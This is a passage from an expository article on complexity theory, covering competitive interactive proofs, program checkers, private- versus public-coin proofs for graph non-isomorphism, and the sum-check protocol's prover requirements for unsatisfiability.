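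The same argument works with memory in place of time. If some language decidable in double-exponential memory lies outside BPEE, then some language in PSPACE has an interactive proof but no competitive one. This assumption is weaker than the one in the theorem about NP, since double-exponential memory is enough to decide everything in NEE. But the resulting language may lie outside NP.

Arvind, Kobler and Schuler, in *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, later removed the need to recognise candidates. They consider honest provers that run in polynomial time with an oracle for any set that has at most about log n members up to length n. Even several such provers together cannot help a verifier accept a language outside BPP.

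### Programs that check other programs

In the procedure above, each copy of the prover uses a fixed list of guessed answers. The argument therefore applies to any kind of proof that is sound against fixed lists, even if it isn't sound against provers that adapt their false answers during the conversation. This extends the result to program checking, which Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced in 1989.

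A checker for a language L receives a program that is supposed to decide L, together with an input x. The checker runs in randomised polynomial time and may call the program on any inputs. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker accepts with probability at least 2/3. If the program's answer on x is wrong, the checker accepts with probability at most 1/3. If the answer on x is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the definition allows either outcome.

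Unlike competitive proofs, checkers must catch both wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers. Their task is easier in another respect, because a program always gives the same answer to the same question, while a cheating prover can adjust its replies to the earlier conversation. To connect the two notions, Blum and Kannan defined function-restricted proofs. The honest prover still runs in polynomial time with an oracle for L, as in a competitive proof, but a cheating prover must fix its reply to every possible message in advance, so no reply can depend on earlier messages.

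Andrew Yao's notion of coherence requires no protection against false answers. A language is coherent if a randomised polynomial-time program, called an examiner, can decide whether x is in it by asking a correct oracle about strings other than x. SAT is coherent because a formula is satisfiable exactly when setting its first variable to 0 or to 1 leaves a satisfiable formula.

| Notion | Who answers the questions | Protection against false answers |
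|---|---|---|
| Competitive interactive proof | a prover who can remember the conversation | the verifier rarely accepts a non-member |
| Function-restricted proof | a prover whose replies are fixed in advance | the verifier rarely accepts a non-member |
| Checker | a program | the checker rarely accepts a wrong answer on x |
| Coherence | a correct oracle, but never about x itself | none |

Every language with a competitive interactive proof has a function-restricted one, because the verifier can run the honest prover's program itself and send the prover only that program's oracle questions. A checker for L also gives a function-restricted proof, in which the verifier asks whether x is in L, rejects if the answer is "no", and otherwise runs the checker. Blum and Kannan showed that a language has a checker exactly when both the language and its complement have function-restricted proofs.

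Every language with a function-restricted proof is coherent. The examiner runs the proof using the oracle for L, except that whenever the proof requires a query about x, the examiner assumes the answer is "yes" instead of asking. If x is in L, all the answers are true, and the proof succeeds with high probability. If x isn't in L, the oracle's answers and the false "yes" still form a fixed list, so by soundness the proof is unlikely to accept.

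If NEE is not contained in BPEE, Bellare and Goldwasser's argument gives a language in NP that has no function-restricted proof, and therefore no checker or competitive interactive proof. The argument doesn't settle whether NP-complete languages such as SAT have checkers. In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow counted this among the most important open questions about checking.

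Coherence is a much weaker property than having a checker. We can turn any language L into a new one that contains 0x and 1x for every x in L. The new language is coherent, since an examiner can decide 0x by querying 1x. But a faulty program may be wrong about both copies, so querying the second doesn't expose the error. If L has no checker, the new language has none either. Therefore, under the same assumption about NEE, some language in NP is coherent but has no checker.

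It is also unclear whether every language with a checker has a competitive interactive proof. For squares modulo a product of a fixed number of primes, Kireeti Kompella and Leonard Adleman found a checker that assumes the program's answers don't depend on earlier questions. Bellare and Goldwasser had to construct their competitive proof for these moduli separately.

### A language without a checker, with no assumptions

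A language that is not coherent has no checker and no competitive interactive proof. Beigel, Bellare and colleagues (1991), in *Languages that are easier than their proofs*, construct such languages in NP under assumptions about triple-exponential time, and in a class just above PSPACE without any assumptions.

Sources give different figures for the memory this second kind of language needs. A library database lists the abstract by Beigel and colleagues with the bound n^(log n). Bellare and Goldwasser give n^(log* n) for a language without a checker and credit the result to Richard Beigel and Joan Feigenbaum and to Hugo Krawczyk. The function log* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. For n = 65,536, the successive values are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* n is 4, while log n is 16. The two figures are compatible, because a language that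 fits within the smaller bound also fits within the larger. The database's copy may have lost the star.

The basic way to construct an incoherent language is to make each possible examiner fail, one at a time. For each examiner, one picks a new string x, works out which verdict the examiner is more likely to give on x, and defines the language so that the opposite verdict is correct. The examiner's behavior on x stays the same because it isn't allowed to query x. Working out the verdict takes polynomial memory for each examiner, but no single polynomial is large enough for all of them, so deciding the language takes slightly more than polynomial memory.

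At this level, we can infer little from the result about how much computational power a prover needs, because only languages in PSPACE have interactive proofs, and nobody has shown that these incoherent languages are in PSPACE. Finding an incoherent language in PSPACE without an assumption would be a breakthrough, because it would prove that PSPACE differs from BPP. Every language in BPP is coherent, since an examiner can decide it without asking anything.

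### Stronger assumptions and artificial languages

Assuming that EE differs from NEE is at least as strong as assuming that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could decide the padded version of every language in NEE, and EE would equal NEE. Nobody has shown the converse, so P could differ from NP while EE equals NEE.

An intermediate assumption is that E ≠ NE, where E and NE are defined like EE and NEE but with the smaller time bound 2^(c·n). Bodirsky and Guzmán-Pro (2025), in *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO*, describe this assumption as stronger than P ≠ NP but common in complexity theory. Bellare and Goldwasser left open whether either of these weaker assumptions is enough for their first theorem. In 1991, Russell Impagliazzo and Madhu Sudan independently reached the theorem's conclusion from the assumption that NE ≠ coNE, where coNE is the class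 of complements of languages in NE. Nobody knew at the time whether this was weaker or stronger than EE ≠ NEE. Alan Selman had assumed just P ≠ NP, but he showed only that the bit-by-bit method fails for some relations, because an oracle for the language may not reveal which beginnings of a string can be completed to a witness.

The constructed language is also very unlike the problems people want to solve. It has at most 63 members up to a length of 4.3 billion bits, so a prover with a stored table of their witnesses could prove any of them by looking up the right entry. Arvind and colleagues show that small circuits, one for each input length, can similarly serve as honest provers for every language in NP with at most polynomially many members up to each length. The theorem about the constructed language instead concerns a single program that has to work for all lengths, and the hard part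 for such a program is producing the table.

Many natural problems have a structure that makes witnesses easy to find with an oracle. Bodirsky and Guzmán-Pro study a large family of problems in which the input may contain part of a solution and the task is to decide whether it can be completed. One example is deciding whether a network with some points already coloured can be fully coloured with three colours so that connected points differ. A prover can colour one more point, ask the oracle whether the colouring can still be completed, and try another colour if the answer is "no". Every problem in the family allows a similar step-by-step search. Unless E equals NE, some languages in NP are not equivalent to any problem in the family, but that alone doesn't make any particular natural problem hard to prove.

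Even where such a search works, a competitive prover can take considerably longer than a decider. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar asked whether an oracle for SAT lets one find satisfying assignments in quasilinear time, meaning n multiplied by a power of log n. They showed that if it does, all of NP can be decided in quasipolynomial time, where the exponent grows only like a power of log n. Few complexity theorists expect NP to be that easy. The bit-by-bit method takes time that grows roughly like n². For a formula with a million symbols, this is much slower than quasilinear time, but the proof still counts as competitive.

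Group isomorphism is another natural candidate for a gap, besides squares modulo N. Given the multiplication tables of two groups with n elements each, the problem is to decide whether renaming the elements of one group turns its table into the other. Such a renaming is a witness, but a reader commented on the Computational Complexity post that nobody knows how to find one with an oracle that only decides whether two groups are isomorphic. For graph isomorphism, one can mark a point by attaching extra points to it and then ask the oracle again, but adding elements to a group's table usually produces something that is not a group.

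Any gap between proving and deciding group isomorphism would be fairly small by the standards of complexity theory. In every group with n elements, some set of at most log₂ n elements generates all the others, and a renaming is fixed once we know where it sends these generators. A prover without any oracle can therefore search for a renaming by trying at most n^(log₂ n) possibilities. For groups with 1,024 elements, this means up to ten generators and 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, which is too many to try in practice. But n^(log₂ n) grows far more slowly than n!, the total number of renamings.

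## Graphs that are not isomorphic, and the price of public coins

A graph is a set of vertices with edges joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. Such a renaming is a witness, and a prover with an oracle for isomorphism can find one by marking vertices one at a time. Proving that two graphs are isomorphic therefore takes little more than the power to decide it. How to prove that two graphs are not isomorphic is less obvious. Graphs with n vertices have n! possible renamings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for n = 20, and nobody knows of a short witness that rules them all out for every non-isomorphic pair.

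Graph non-isomorphism has an interactive proof in which the honest prover only needs to be able to decide isomorphism, but the verifier has to keep its random choices secret. In another proof, the prover sees all of the verifier's random choices, but the honest prover has to solve a search problem that seems much harder than deciding isomorphism.

### Guessing which graph the verifier shuffled

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, use a hidden coin, as in the proof for non-squares. The prover claims that the graphs G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic, and each round has three steps:

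1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁, renames the vertices of the chosen graph at random, and sends the resulting graph H.
2. The prover replies "G₀" or "G₁".
3. The verifier rejects the claim if the reply doesn't match its coin.

If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to exactly one of the two graphs. The honest prover uses its oracle to check whether H is isomorphic to G₀, so it always answers correctly. An oracle for non-isomorphism works just as well, so the proof is competitive.

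Suppose a cheating prover claims that two isomorphic graphs are not isomorphic, for instance two paths on the vertices 1, 2 and 3, one with 2 in the middle and the other with 3. After a random renaming, each vertex is in the middle with probability 1/3, whichever path the verifier started from. The shuffled graph H therefore contains no information about the coin, and even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. Goldreich and colleagues run one round for each edge of the graph, all at once, so the verifier sends all the shuffled graphs in one message and the prover answers them in another. For graphs with 30 edges, a cheater succeeds with probability 2⁻³⁰, or less than one in a billion.

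Isomorphism and non-isomorphism thus both have competitive proofs, so by Blum and Kannan's theorem graph isomorphism also has a checker. In 1991 the fastest known algorithm for deciding isomorphism took time exponential in roughly the square root of n. László Babai presented a quasipolynomial-time algorithm in 2015, but nobody has found a polynomial-time one.

### Counting instead of guessing

If the prover could see the verifier's coin, it could pass every round of the shuffling protocol even if the graphs were isomorphic. Babai had proposed a model of interactive proofs, called Arthur–Merlin games, in which the verifier can't hide its coin flips from the prover. The verifier sends only random strings and runs a deterministic check on the conversation at the end. Complexity theorists call such proofs public-coin and ordinary interactive proofs private-coin.

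Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, showed how to convert any private-coin proof into a public-coin proof for the same language, adding at most two messages. Theorists like public-coin proofs because they are easier to analyse and to relate to other complexity classes. For example, Goldreich and colleagues combined the conversion with other results to show that if graph isomorphism were NP-complete, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, and few researchers expect it to collapse that way, so graph isomorphism is probably not NP-complete. The argument puts no limit on the prover's power, so any extra computation the conversion requires of the prover doesn't matter there.

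For graphs, the conversion rests on the fact that two non-isomorphic graphs have more relabelled copies between them than two isomorphic ones. To get an exact count, we also have to include automorphisms, the renamings that leave a graph's edges as they were. Let S be the set of pairs (H, α) in which H is a relabelled copy of G₀ or G₁ and α is an automorphism of H. On three vertices, a path and a triangle contribute the following pairs:

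| Graph | Relabelled copies | Automorphisms of each copy | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Triangle | 1 | 6 | 6 |

A path on three vertices has three copies because any vertex can be in the middle, and each copy has two automorphisms because its ends can stay in place or swap. If G₀ is a path and G₁ is a triangle, S has 12 elements. If both are paths, they have the same copies, so S has 6.

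In general, every graph with n vertices contributes n! pairs, because a graph with more automorphisms has proportionally fewer copies. S therefore has 2·n! elements if the graphs are not isomorphic and n! if they are. Counting only the copies would not reliably distinguish the two cases. On three vertices, a triangle and a graph with no edges have only two copies between them, fewer than the three that two isomorphic paths have.

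### Proving that a set is large

The prover now has to convince the verifier that S has 2·n! elements, which is far too many to list. The verifier picks a random hash function, which assigns every possible pair to one of a fixed number of boxes. It also picks a random box and sends both choices to the prover, who must reply with an element of S in that box. The prover also sends a renaming that turns G₀ or G₁ into H, so the verifier can check that the pair belongs to S. The larger S is, the more likely the chosen box contains one of its elements.

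Suppose the graphs have three vertices and there are 16 boxes. If S has 6 elements, the chosen box contains at least one of them with probability at most 6/16, or 37.5%, and a cheating prover cannot succeed when the box is empty. If S has 12 elements, their individual chances of landing in the chosen box add up to 12/16, and we subtract the overlaps. There are 66 pairs of elements, and both members of a given pair land in the box with probability 1/256, so the honest prover succeeds with probability at least 12/16 − 66/256, or about 49%.

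To widen the gap between 37.5% and 49%, the verifier can ask for a list of seven elements and hash the whole list. There are 12⁷ lists, or about 36 million, if the graphs are not isomorphic, and 6⁷, or about 280,000, if they are. *6.841 Advanced Complexity* (Sudan and Sastry, 2003) describes a version of the protocol that needs the two possible sizes to differ by a factor of 100, so this ratio of 128 is enough. That version would use about 2.1 million boxes here, and a cheating prover would succeed at most 13% of the time. An honest prover can expect about 17 suitable lists in the chosen box and finds at least one with probability above 94%.

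The calculation assumes that the honest prover can find whatever is in the box. On three vertices it can go through the whole set. On 20 vertices, S has about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ elements, even without forming lists, and there must be a similar number of boxes. Trying elements at random would take about as many attempts as there are boxes.

An isomorphism oracle doesn't seem to help with this search. The prover can easily produce elements of S without it, by renaming the vertices of G₀ or G₁ at random and using the automorphism that changes nothing. The hard part is finding an element in the right box, and nobody knows how to turn "does some copy of G₀ land in this box?" into a question about whether graphs are isomorphic, which is the only kind the oracle answers.

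An oracle for an NP-complete language would be enough, because the prover could then find the element bit by bit, as with satisfying assignments. More generally, Haitner, Mahmoody and Xiao showed that a prover with an NP oracle can carry out the conversion from private to public coins in polynomial time. So the known public-coin proof requires an honest prover who can solve NP problems, while the private-coin proof only requires one who can decide isomorphism, even though the claim and the verifier's computing power are the same in both.

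Nobody has proved that the public-coin prover needs the extra power. As with squares modulo N, proving this would also show that the problem is not in P, because if it were, the verifier could compare the graphs on its own.

### Why a general conversion can't keep the prover cheap

Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion does not preserve the honest prover's running time up to a polynomial factor for every interactive proof. *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity* (Vadhan, 2000) showed that no black-box conversion can do this if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but every randomised polynomial-time program has only a negligible chance of inverting it on the output of a random input. Most cryptography depends on such functions.

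In a black-box conversion, the new prover can run the original prover and verifier as subroutines but can't look inside them, and the new verifier can run the original verifier in the same way. Neither the new prover nor the new verifier can read the disputed input directly.

*On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) extended this result, and an early version of the paper explains Vadhan's argument. The input is two circuits, X₀ and X₁, that each turn n random bits into 3n output bits. Either the circuits have no output in common or each output has the same probability under both, and the prover claims the first. The private-coin proof resembles the one for graphs. The verifier secretly picks a circuit, runs it on random bits and sends the output, and the prover replies with which circuit produced it. Access to the original prover therefore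 amounts to access to an oracle for deciding whether a given string is an output of X₁.

A public-coin prover receives only random strings, so it has to find its own questions for this oracle. If the claim is true and the prover gets a string by running X₀ or X₁, it already knows which circuit the string came from. If it makes up a string in some other way, the string is almost certainly not an output. For n = 100, X₁ has at most 2¹⁰⁰ outputs among 2³⁰⁰ possible strings, so a random string is an output with probability at most 2⁻²⁰⁰. The prover can answer "no" for all such strings without asking. So when the claim is true, a prover can do practically as well without the oracle as with it.

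Suppose a black-box conversion gave a polynomial-time prover. A single machine could then run both this prover, without its oracle, and the new verifier. The verifier would usually accept if the claim was true and reject if it was false, because the simulated prover would then be a cheating prover. The machine could therefore tell true claims from false ones in polynomial time just by running the circuits.

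Vadhan uses one-way functions to construct circuits for which this is impossible. X₀ and X₁ behave like two unrelated random functions when the claim is true, while X₀ is X₁ with its inputs shuffled when the claim is false. To distinguish these cases, a program would have to find an input to each circuit that gives the same output. If the shuffling and the functions were truly random and n = 100, a million runs of each circuit would find such a match with probability below one in 10¹⁸.

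In the private-coin proof, the verifier sends the prover outputs that the prover didn't compute itself. The power to recognise outputs is useful only for outputs like these, and with public coins the verifier can no longer ask about them.

Vadhan's theorem doesn't settle the case of graphs, because a prover who can read G₀ and G₁ may be able to use their structure. Hada (2004) points out in *A Note on Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity* that Vadhan's proof depends on the ban on reading the input. Without the ban, Hada obtained a similar negative result, but only under a non-standard assumption. The proof of IP = PSPACE gives a non-black-box conversion to public coins, but it makes the honest prover's work much harder, because the prover has to solve PSPACE problems.

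### When an efficient conversion exists

Arnon and Rothblum asked what would make the public-coin prover efficient. For simplicity, we assume that neither graph in the protocol has an automorphism except the one that changes nothing. There is an easily computed function that takes a hash function and the verifier's secret choices (the coin and the renaming), and outputs the hash function and the box in which the shuffled graph lands. The public-coin prover receives a hash function and a box and has to find choices that lead to that box, which means inverting the function. The verifier chooses the box at random, and if there are few enough boxes, the hash function and box that the prover receives have nearly the same distribution as the function's output on random inputs. The prover would therefore need only one call to a program that inverts the function on typical outputs.

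Other proofs are more complicated because the verifier's messages may not be equally likely. The prover then also has to show that many coin sequences lead to the message it picked. An inverter that always returned the smallest suitable coin sequence, for example, would favour some messages over others, and the next inversion could fail because its input no longer came from the right distribution. Arnon and Rothblum therefore use inverters that return a nearly random solution, and they had to change Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion so that these inverters would be enough. Impagliazzo and Luby had already shown that such inverters exist if one-way functions don't.

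The positive result assumes that there are no infinitely-often auxiliary-input one-way functions, which is slightly stronger than assuming that there are no ordinary one-way functions. Such a function has a public parameter, such as the pair of graphs. Each inverter has to fail only for infinitely many values of the parameter, and these values may differ from one inverter to the next. If no such functions exist, every language with a constant-round private-coin proof also has a constant-round public-coin proof whose honest prover is at most polynomially slower. This covers the graph protocol, which takes only two messages. A similar theorem holds for doubly efficient proofs, whose honest provers run in polynomial time, if the original proof has a small enough chance of accepting a false claim.

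Arnon and Rothblum show that if ordinary one-way functions exist, no black-box conversion turns every doubly efficient private-coin proof into a doubly efficient public-coin one. They add to Vadhan's problem a third circuit that recognises the outputs of the other two, which lets the private-coin prover run in polynomial time. Their result holds even if the public-coin proof only has to be sound against cheating provers with limited computing power.

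Every ordinary one-way function is also one of the weaker type, but the weaker type might exist without the ordinary one, and then neither of the two theorems applies. Even if one-way functions exist, the particular function from the graph protocol could still be easy to invert. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) shows similarly that, for proofs with a constant number of rounds, either one-way functions of the weaker type exist or every such private-coin proof has an equivalent public-coin one. The intuition is that if a verifier can hide its coins from a party with limited computing power, the map from its coins to its messages should be hard to invert.

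Some proofs can be converted efficiently without any assumption about one-way functions. Arnon and Rothblum show that it is enough to be able to estimate, for every unfinished conversation, how many of the verifier's coin sequences fit the messages sent so far. The prover and verifier then build a typical conversation piece by piece, though this takes many more rounds. The method works whenever the verifier tosses only about log n coins, because the prover can go through every sequence. With 20 coins, for example, there are about a million. Arnon and Rothblum used this to obtain a public-coin proof with an efficient prover for distinguishing bipartite graphs from certain graphs that are far from bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its vertices split into two groups with edges only between the groups.

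The shuffling protocol doesn't seem to meet this condition. For 20 vertices, the verifier already needs about 62 coins, and counting the sequences that fit part of a message can be very hard. Suppose that in the part sent so far, the first k vertices of the shuffled graph are all joined to one another. Some coin sequence fits this only if G₀ or G₁ contains k such vertices. Deciding whether a graph contains k vertices all joined to one another is NP-complete, so an isomorphism oracle is unlikely to be enough for this count.

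## Unsatisfiable formulas and the prover who must count

A prover only has to send a satisfying assignment to show that a formula is satisfiable, but to show that a formula is unsatisfiable, it has to convince the verifier that all 2ⁿ assignments fail. The honest prover in the standard proof does this by counting satisfying assignments, which seems to take far more power than deciding whether any exist. Quantified formulas are at least as hard to decide, yet a prover that can decide them also has enough power to convince the verifier of the true ones.

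### Why no short witness is known

A formula with 100 variables has too many assignments for a verifier to check them all, and a random sample can easily miss a satisfying one. If exactly one assignment satisfies the formula, a billion random tries will find it with probability below 10⁻²¹. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short witness of its unsatisfiability, NP would equal coNP and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to NP. Few complexity theorists expect this, although nobody has ruled it out.

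For several years interaction didn't seem to help either. In 1988 Fortnow and Michael Sipser described an oracle such that, if all parties can query it, some coNP language has no interactive proof. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992) that theorists generally believed interactive proofs covered little more than NP. They then found an interactive proof for every language in coNP. The 1988 result doesn't rule this out because their proof rewrites the problem as a polynomial and evaluates it at numbers other than 0 and 1, while an arbitrary oracle answers questions about strings of bits and provides no such polynomial.

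### Turning a formula into a polynomial

The original protocol concerns the permanent, a property of matrices. Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, adapted it to formulas. The version below follows *Non-deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* by Babai, Fortnow and Lund.

The translation replaces "not A" with 1 − A, "A and B" with A·B, and "A or B" with 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). If all the variables are 0 or 1, the resulting polynomial is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Take the formula

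(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x).

It is unsatisfiable, because the last clause forces x to be 0, after which the first clause needs y = 1 and the second needs y = 0. The three clauses become x + y − xy, 1 − y + xy and 1 − x, and the formula becomes their product:

F(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + xy)(1 − x).

The sum of F over all 0/1 inputs is the number of satisfying assignments. The prover therefore claims that F(0,0) + F(0,1) + F(1,0) + F(1,1) = 0.

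To keep the numbers short, both parties calculate modulo a prime p. The prime has to be larger than 2ⁿ, since otherwise the number of satisfying assignments could be a non-zero multiple of p, which is zero modulo p. Our formula has four possible assignments, so p = 101 is large enough. For longer formulas, the prover can supply the prime along with a short proof that it is prime.

### The sum-check protocol

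The protocol handles one variable per round. The prover leaves that variable open, sums F over all 0/1 values of the later variables, and sends the result, a polynomial in that variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim. It then picks a random number r between 0 and p − 1 and fixes the variable to r. The polynomial's value at r becomes the claim for the next round.

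1. The prover sums over y and sends F(x,0) + F(x,1) = 2x(1 − x). This polynomial is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its values add up to 0, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks r = 5. Since 2·5·(−4) = −40, which is 61 modulo 101, the new claim is that F(5,0) + F(5,1) = 61.
3. The prover sends F(5, y) = −4(5 − 4y)(1 + 4y). Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are both −20, and their sum is again −40, or 61.
4. The verifier picks 7 for y. The prover's polynomial gives −4·(−23)·29 = 2,668, which is 42 modulo 101.
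5. The verifier evaluates F(5,7) on its own. The three clause polynomials give −23, 29 and −4, whose product is 42. The two numbers agree, so the verifier accepts.

With n variables, the sum has 2ⁿ terms, but the verifier only reads n short polynomials and evaluates F once. An honest prover always convinces the verifier. The verifier sends only random numbers, so the proof is already public-coin and doesn't need the kind of conversion that makes the prover's work harder for graphs.

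### How the protocol catches a false claim

If we drop the clause (not x), the formula becomes satisfiable. Both assignments with x = 1 satisfy (x or y) and (x or not y), so the sum is 2. Suppose a cheating prover still claims that the sum is 0. The correct first message is 2x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, which would expose the lie, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. The verifier accepts only polynomials of degree at most 2, because x occurs in two clauses, and any two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two points.

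The cheating prover can choose those two points. For example, 2x + 25(x − 2)(x − 3) agrees with 2x at x = 2 and x = 3. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 are 49 and 52, which add up to 0, so the polynomial passes the first check. If the verifier picks 2 or 3, the next claim is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on. If the verifier picks 5, the next claim is that the remaining sum is 59, when it is actually 10. The prover then has to lie again in the second round. Unless it gets lucky there, the verifier discovers the lie when it evaluates the polynomial itself.

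The prover gets lucky with probability at most 2/101 in each round, so it succeeds with probability below 4%, however much computing power it has. In general, Babai and colleagues show that a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most dm/|I|, where m is the number of variables, d is the largest degree in any variable, and |I| is the number of values the verifier picks from. For 100 variables that each occur in at most 20 clauses, and a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, this bound is less than 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

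A verifier that tests random assignments will almost certainly miss a single satisfying assignment among 2¹⁰⁰. In the sum-check protocol, that one assignment forces a prover who claims the formula is unsatisfiable to send a wrong polynomial, which differs from the right one at almost every point. Error-correcting codes use the same property of polynomials to make small differences between messages easy to detect.

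### What the honest prover has to compute

The polynomial in the honest prover's first message is easy to evaluate at x = 0 and x = 1, where it counts satisfying assignments and so equals 0 for an unsatisfiable formula. But determining a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 values, so the prover also needs values at points such as x = 2. In the example, F(2,0) and F(2,1) are both −2, even though no assignment satisfies the formula. With n variables, the prover has to add up 2ⁿ⁻¹ such terms. A satisfiability oracle reports only whether F is non-zero at some 0/1 input, and nobody knows how to get the sum from such answers.

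Any program that produces the honest messages in the sum-check protocol can also count satisfying assignments. Take any formula φ and add a new variable w with the clauses (w) and (not w). These two clauses contradict each other, so the new formula is unsatisfiable. Its polynomial is w(1 − w) times the polynomial of φ, so if w comes first, the honest first message is w(1 − w) times the number of satisfying assignments of φ. For instance, (x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z) has two satisfying assignments, so the message would be 2w(1 − w). An honest prover must therefore count the satisfying assignments of φ, even though the new formula is easy to decide. This applies only to the sum-check protocol, and a different proof of unsatisfiability might need less computation.

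The power to count is also sufficient. Modulo 101, −2 is the same as 99, so the value of the first message at x = 2 is 99 + 99. For each value of y, we list the pairs (y, 1), (y, 2) and so on up to (y, 99). This gives 198 pairs, and 198 is 97 modulo 101, which is the same as the correct value, −4. A program can quickly test whether a given pair is on the list, so counting the pairs is a problem in #P and can be translated into counting the satisfying assignments of another formula. The translation takes polynomial time, and the same method gives every value the prover needs in every round.

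Exact counting seems much more powerful than deciding satisfiability. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time program with a #P oracle can decide every language in the polynomial hierarchy, so the hierarchy would collapse if a satisfiability oracle were enough for exact counting. A randomised program with a satisfiability oracle can estimate the number of satisfying assignments to within, say, 1%, using hash functions much like those in the public-coin proof for graphs. But the sum-check verifier compares exact remainders modulo p, so even an estimate that is off by one is useless.

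Fortnow's blog post *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004) notes that all known proofs of unsatisfiability seem to need a prover that can count, at least modulo some fixed k. In a scheme by Babai and colleagues, counting modulo 2 can be enough. The verifier picks a random set of assignments from a suitable family, and the prover shows that an even number of them satisfy the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, that number is always 0. If it is satisfiable and has m variables, the number is odd with probability at least 1/(4(m + 1)). For 100 variables this is 1/404, so a few thousand repetitions will almost certainly expose a false claim. The prover still needs a great deal of power, because Toda showed that randomised programs able to count modulo 2 can decide the whole polynomial hierarchy. In 2004, nobody knew of a proof of unsatisfiability whose prover stayed within the hierarchy.

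### Harder languages with smaller gaps

Consider the language of pairs (φ, k) for which φ has at least k satisfying assignments. This language is at least as hard as satisfiability, which is the case k = 1. But it has a competitive proof. The prover finds the exact count by binary search, asking its oracle about n + 1 values of k, and then uses the sum-check protocol to prove that the count is right. Each value it has to send is the count for some other formula, which it again finds by binary search. (An oracle that only confirms correct pairs of a formula and its exact count would be less useful, because the prover would first have to guess the count.)

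The permanent, the subject of the original protocol by Lund and colleagues, shows this even more directly. Each way of choosing one entry from every row of an N × N matrix, with no two in the same column, gives a product of N entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. If the rows stand for workers and the columns for jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different suitable job. Valiant proved that computing it is as hard as any problem in #P.

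The permanent of an N × N matrix is a weighted sum of the permanents of N smaller matrices. If a verifier asked for those N values, checked the sum, and then examined each value in the same way, it would end up with N! claims. Lund and colleagues avoid this by merging claims two at a time. Suppose the prover claims that the matrix C with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix D with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1) both have permanent 1. The matrix C + t(D − C) equals C at t = 0 and D at t = 1. Its rows are (1 − t, t) and (t, 1), so its permanent is 1 − t + t². The prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier checks that it equals 1 at t = 0 and t = 1. The verifier then picks a random t, say 5, and keeps only the claim that the matrix with rows (−4, 5) and (5, 1) has permanent 21.

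If either of the two original claims was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false too, for the same reason as in the sum-check protocol. After fewer than N² steps, the matrix shrinks to a single number, which the verifier can read. The prover sends only permanents and polynomials that it can reconstruct from a few permanents, so an oracle for the permanent is enough for it to carry out the protocol.

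*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) extended the method to true quantified formulas. One example is the statement that for every x there exists a y that satisfies (x or y) and (not x or not y), which is true because y can be the opposite of x. The polynomial of the inner formula is x at y = 0 and 1 − x at y = 1. "There exists a y" combines these two values as "or" does, giving 1 − x + x². "For every x" multiplies the values of this new polynomial at x = 0 and x = 1, giving 1·1 = 1, which means "true".

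Each quantifier multiplies two polynomials, which can double the degree in the remaining variables. After 100 quantifiers the degree could reach 2¹⁰⁰, and the prover could no longer write down its message. Shamir kept the degree low by introducing extra variables. Alexander Shen later found a simpler method, which replaces x² with x. This changes nothing at x = 0 and x = 1, the only values the quantifiers range over. In the example, 1 − x + x² becomes 1 − x + x, which is 1. Extra rounds let the verifier check that the prover made each replacement correctly.

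The honest prover's messages now involve alternating sums and products over exponentially many assignments. Polynomial space is still enough to compute them, so the prover can get them from an oracle for true quantified formulas.

| Language | Oracle that the honest prover needs in the best-known proof | Does deciding suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable formulas | satisfiability | yes |
| Unsatisfiable formulas | counting | not known |
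| Formulas with at least k satisfying assignments | counting | yes |
| True quantified formulas | true quantified formulas | yes |

The proof of unsatisfiability turns a yes-or-no question into questions about sums, which a satisfiability oracle doesn't seem able to answer. Proofs for the two harder languages involve the same kinds of questions, but the prover's oracle for those languages is strong enough to answer them. So the gap between deciding and proving can disappear as the language gets harder.

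### Checking a program that says "unsatisfiable"

Suppose a program for satisfiability may contain errors. If it answers "satisfiable", its user can extract an assignment bit by bit and test it. If it answers "unsatisfiable", there is no assignment to test, so a checker would have to confirm the answer by running the program on other formulas. Satisfiable formulas have a function-restricted proof, in which a cheating prover's answers are fixed in advance. Fortnow's post explains that, by Blum and Kannan's theorem, satisfiability is therefore checkable if and only if unsatisfiability also has a function-restricted proof.

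Testing whether the program's answers are consistent with one another is not enough. For example, a faulty program might be given a formula with 100 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. It might wrongly answer "unsatisfiable" for this formula and for every formula obtained by setting its first k variables as in that assignment, for k up to 99, and answer correctly for all other formulas. A user who sets the variables one at a time will find a contradiction only after giving the first 99 the right values, which happens with probability 2⁻⁹⁹ if the values are chosen at random. Cleverer questions might catch the error, but nobody knows of any that work for every faulty program.

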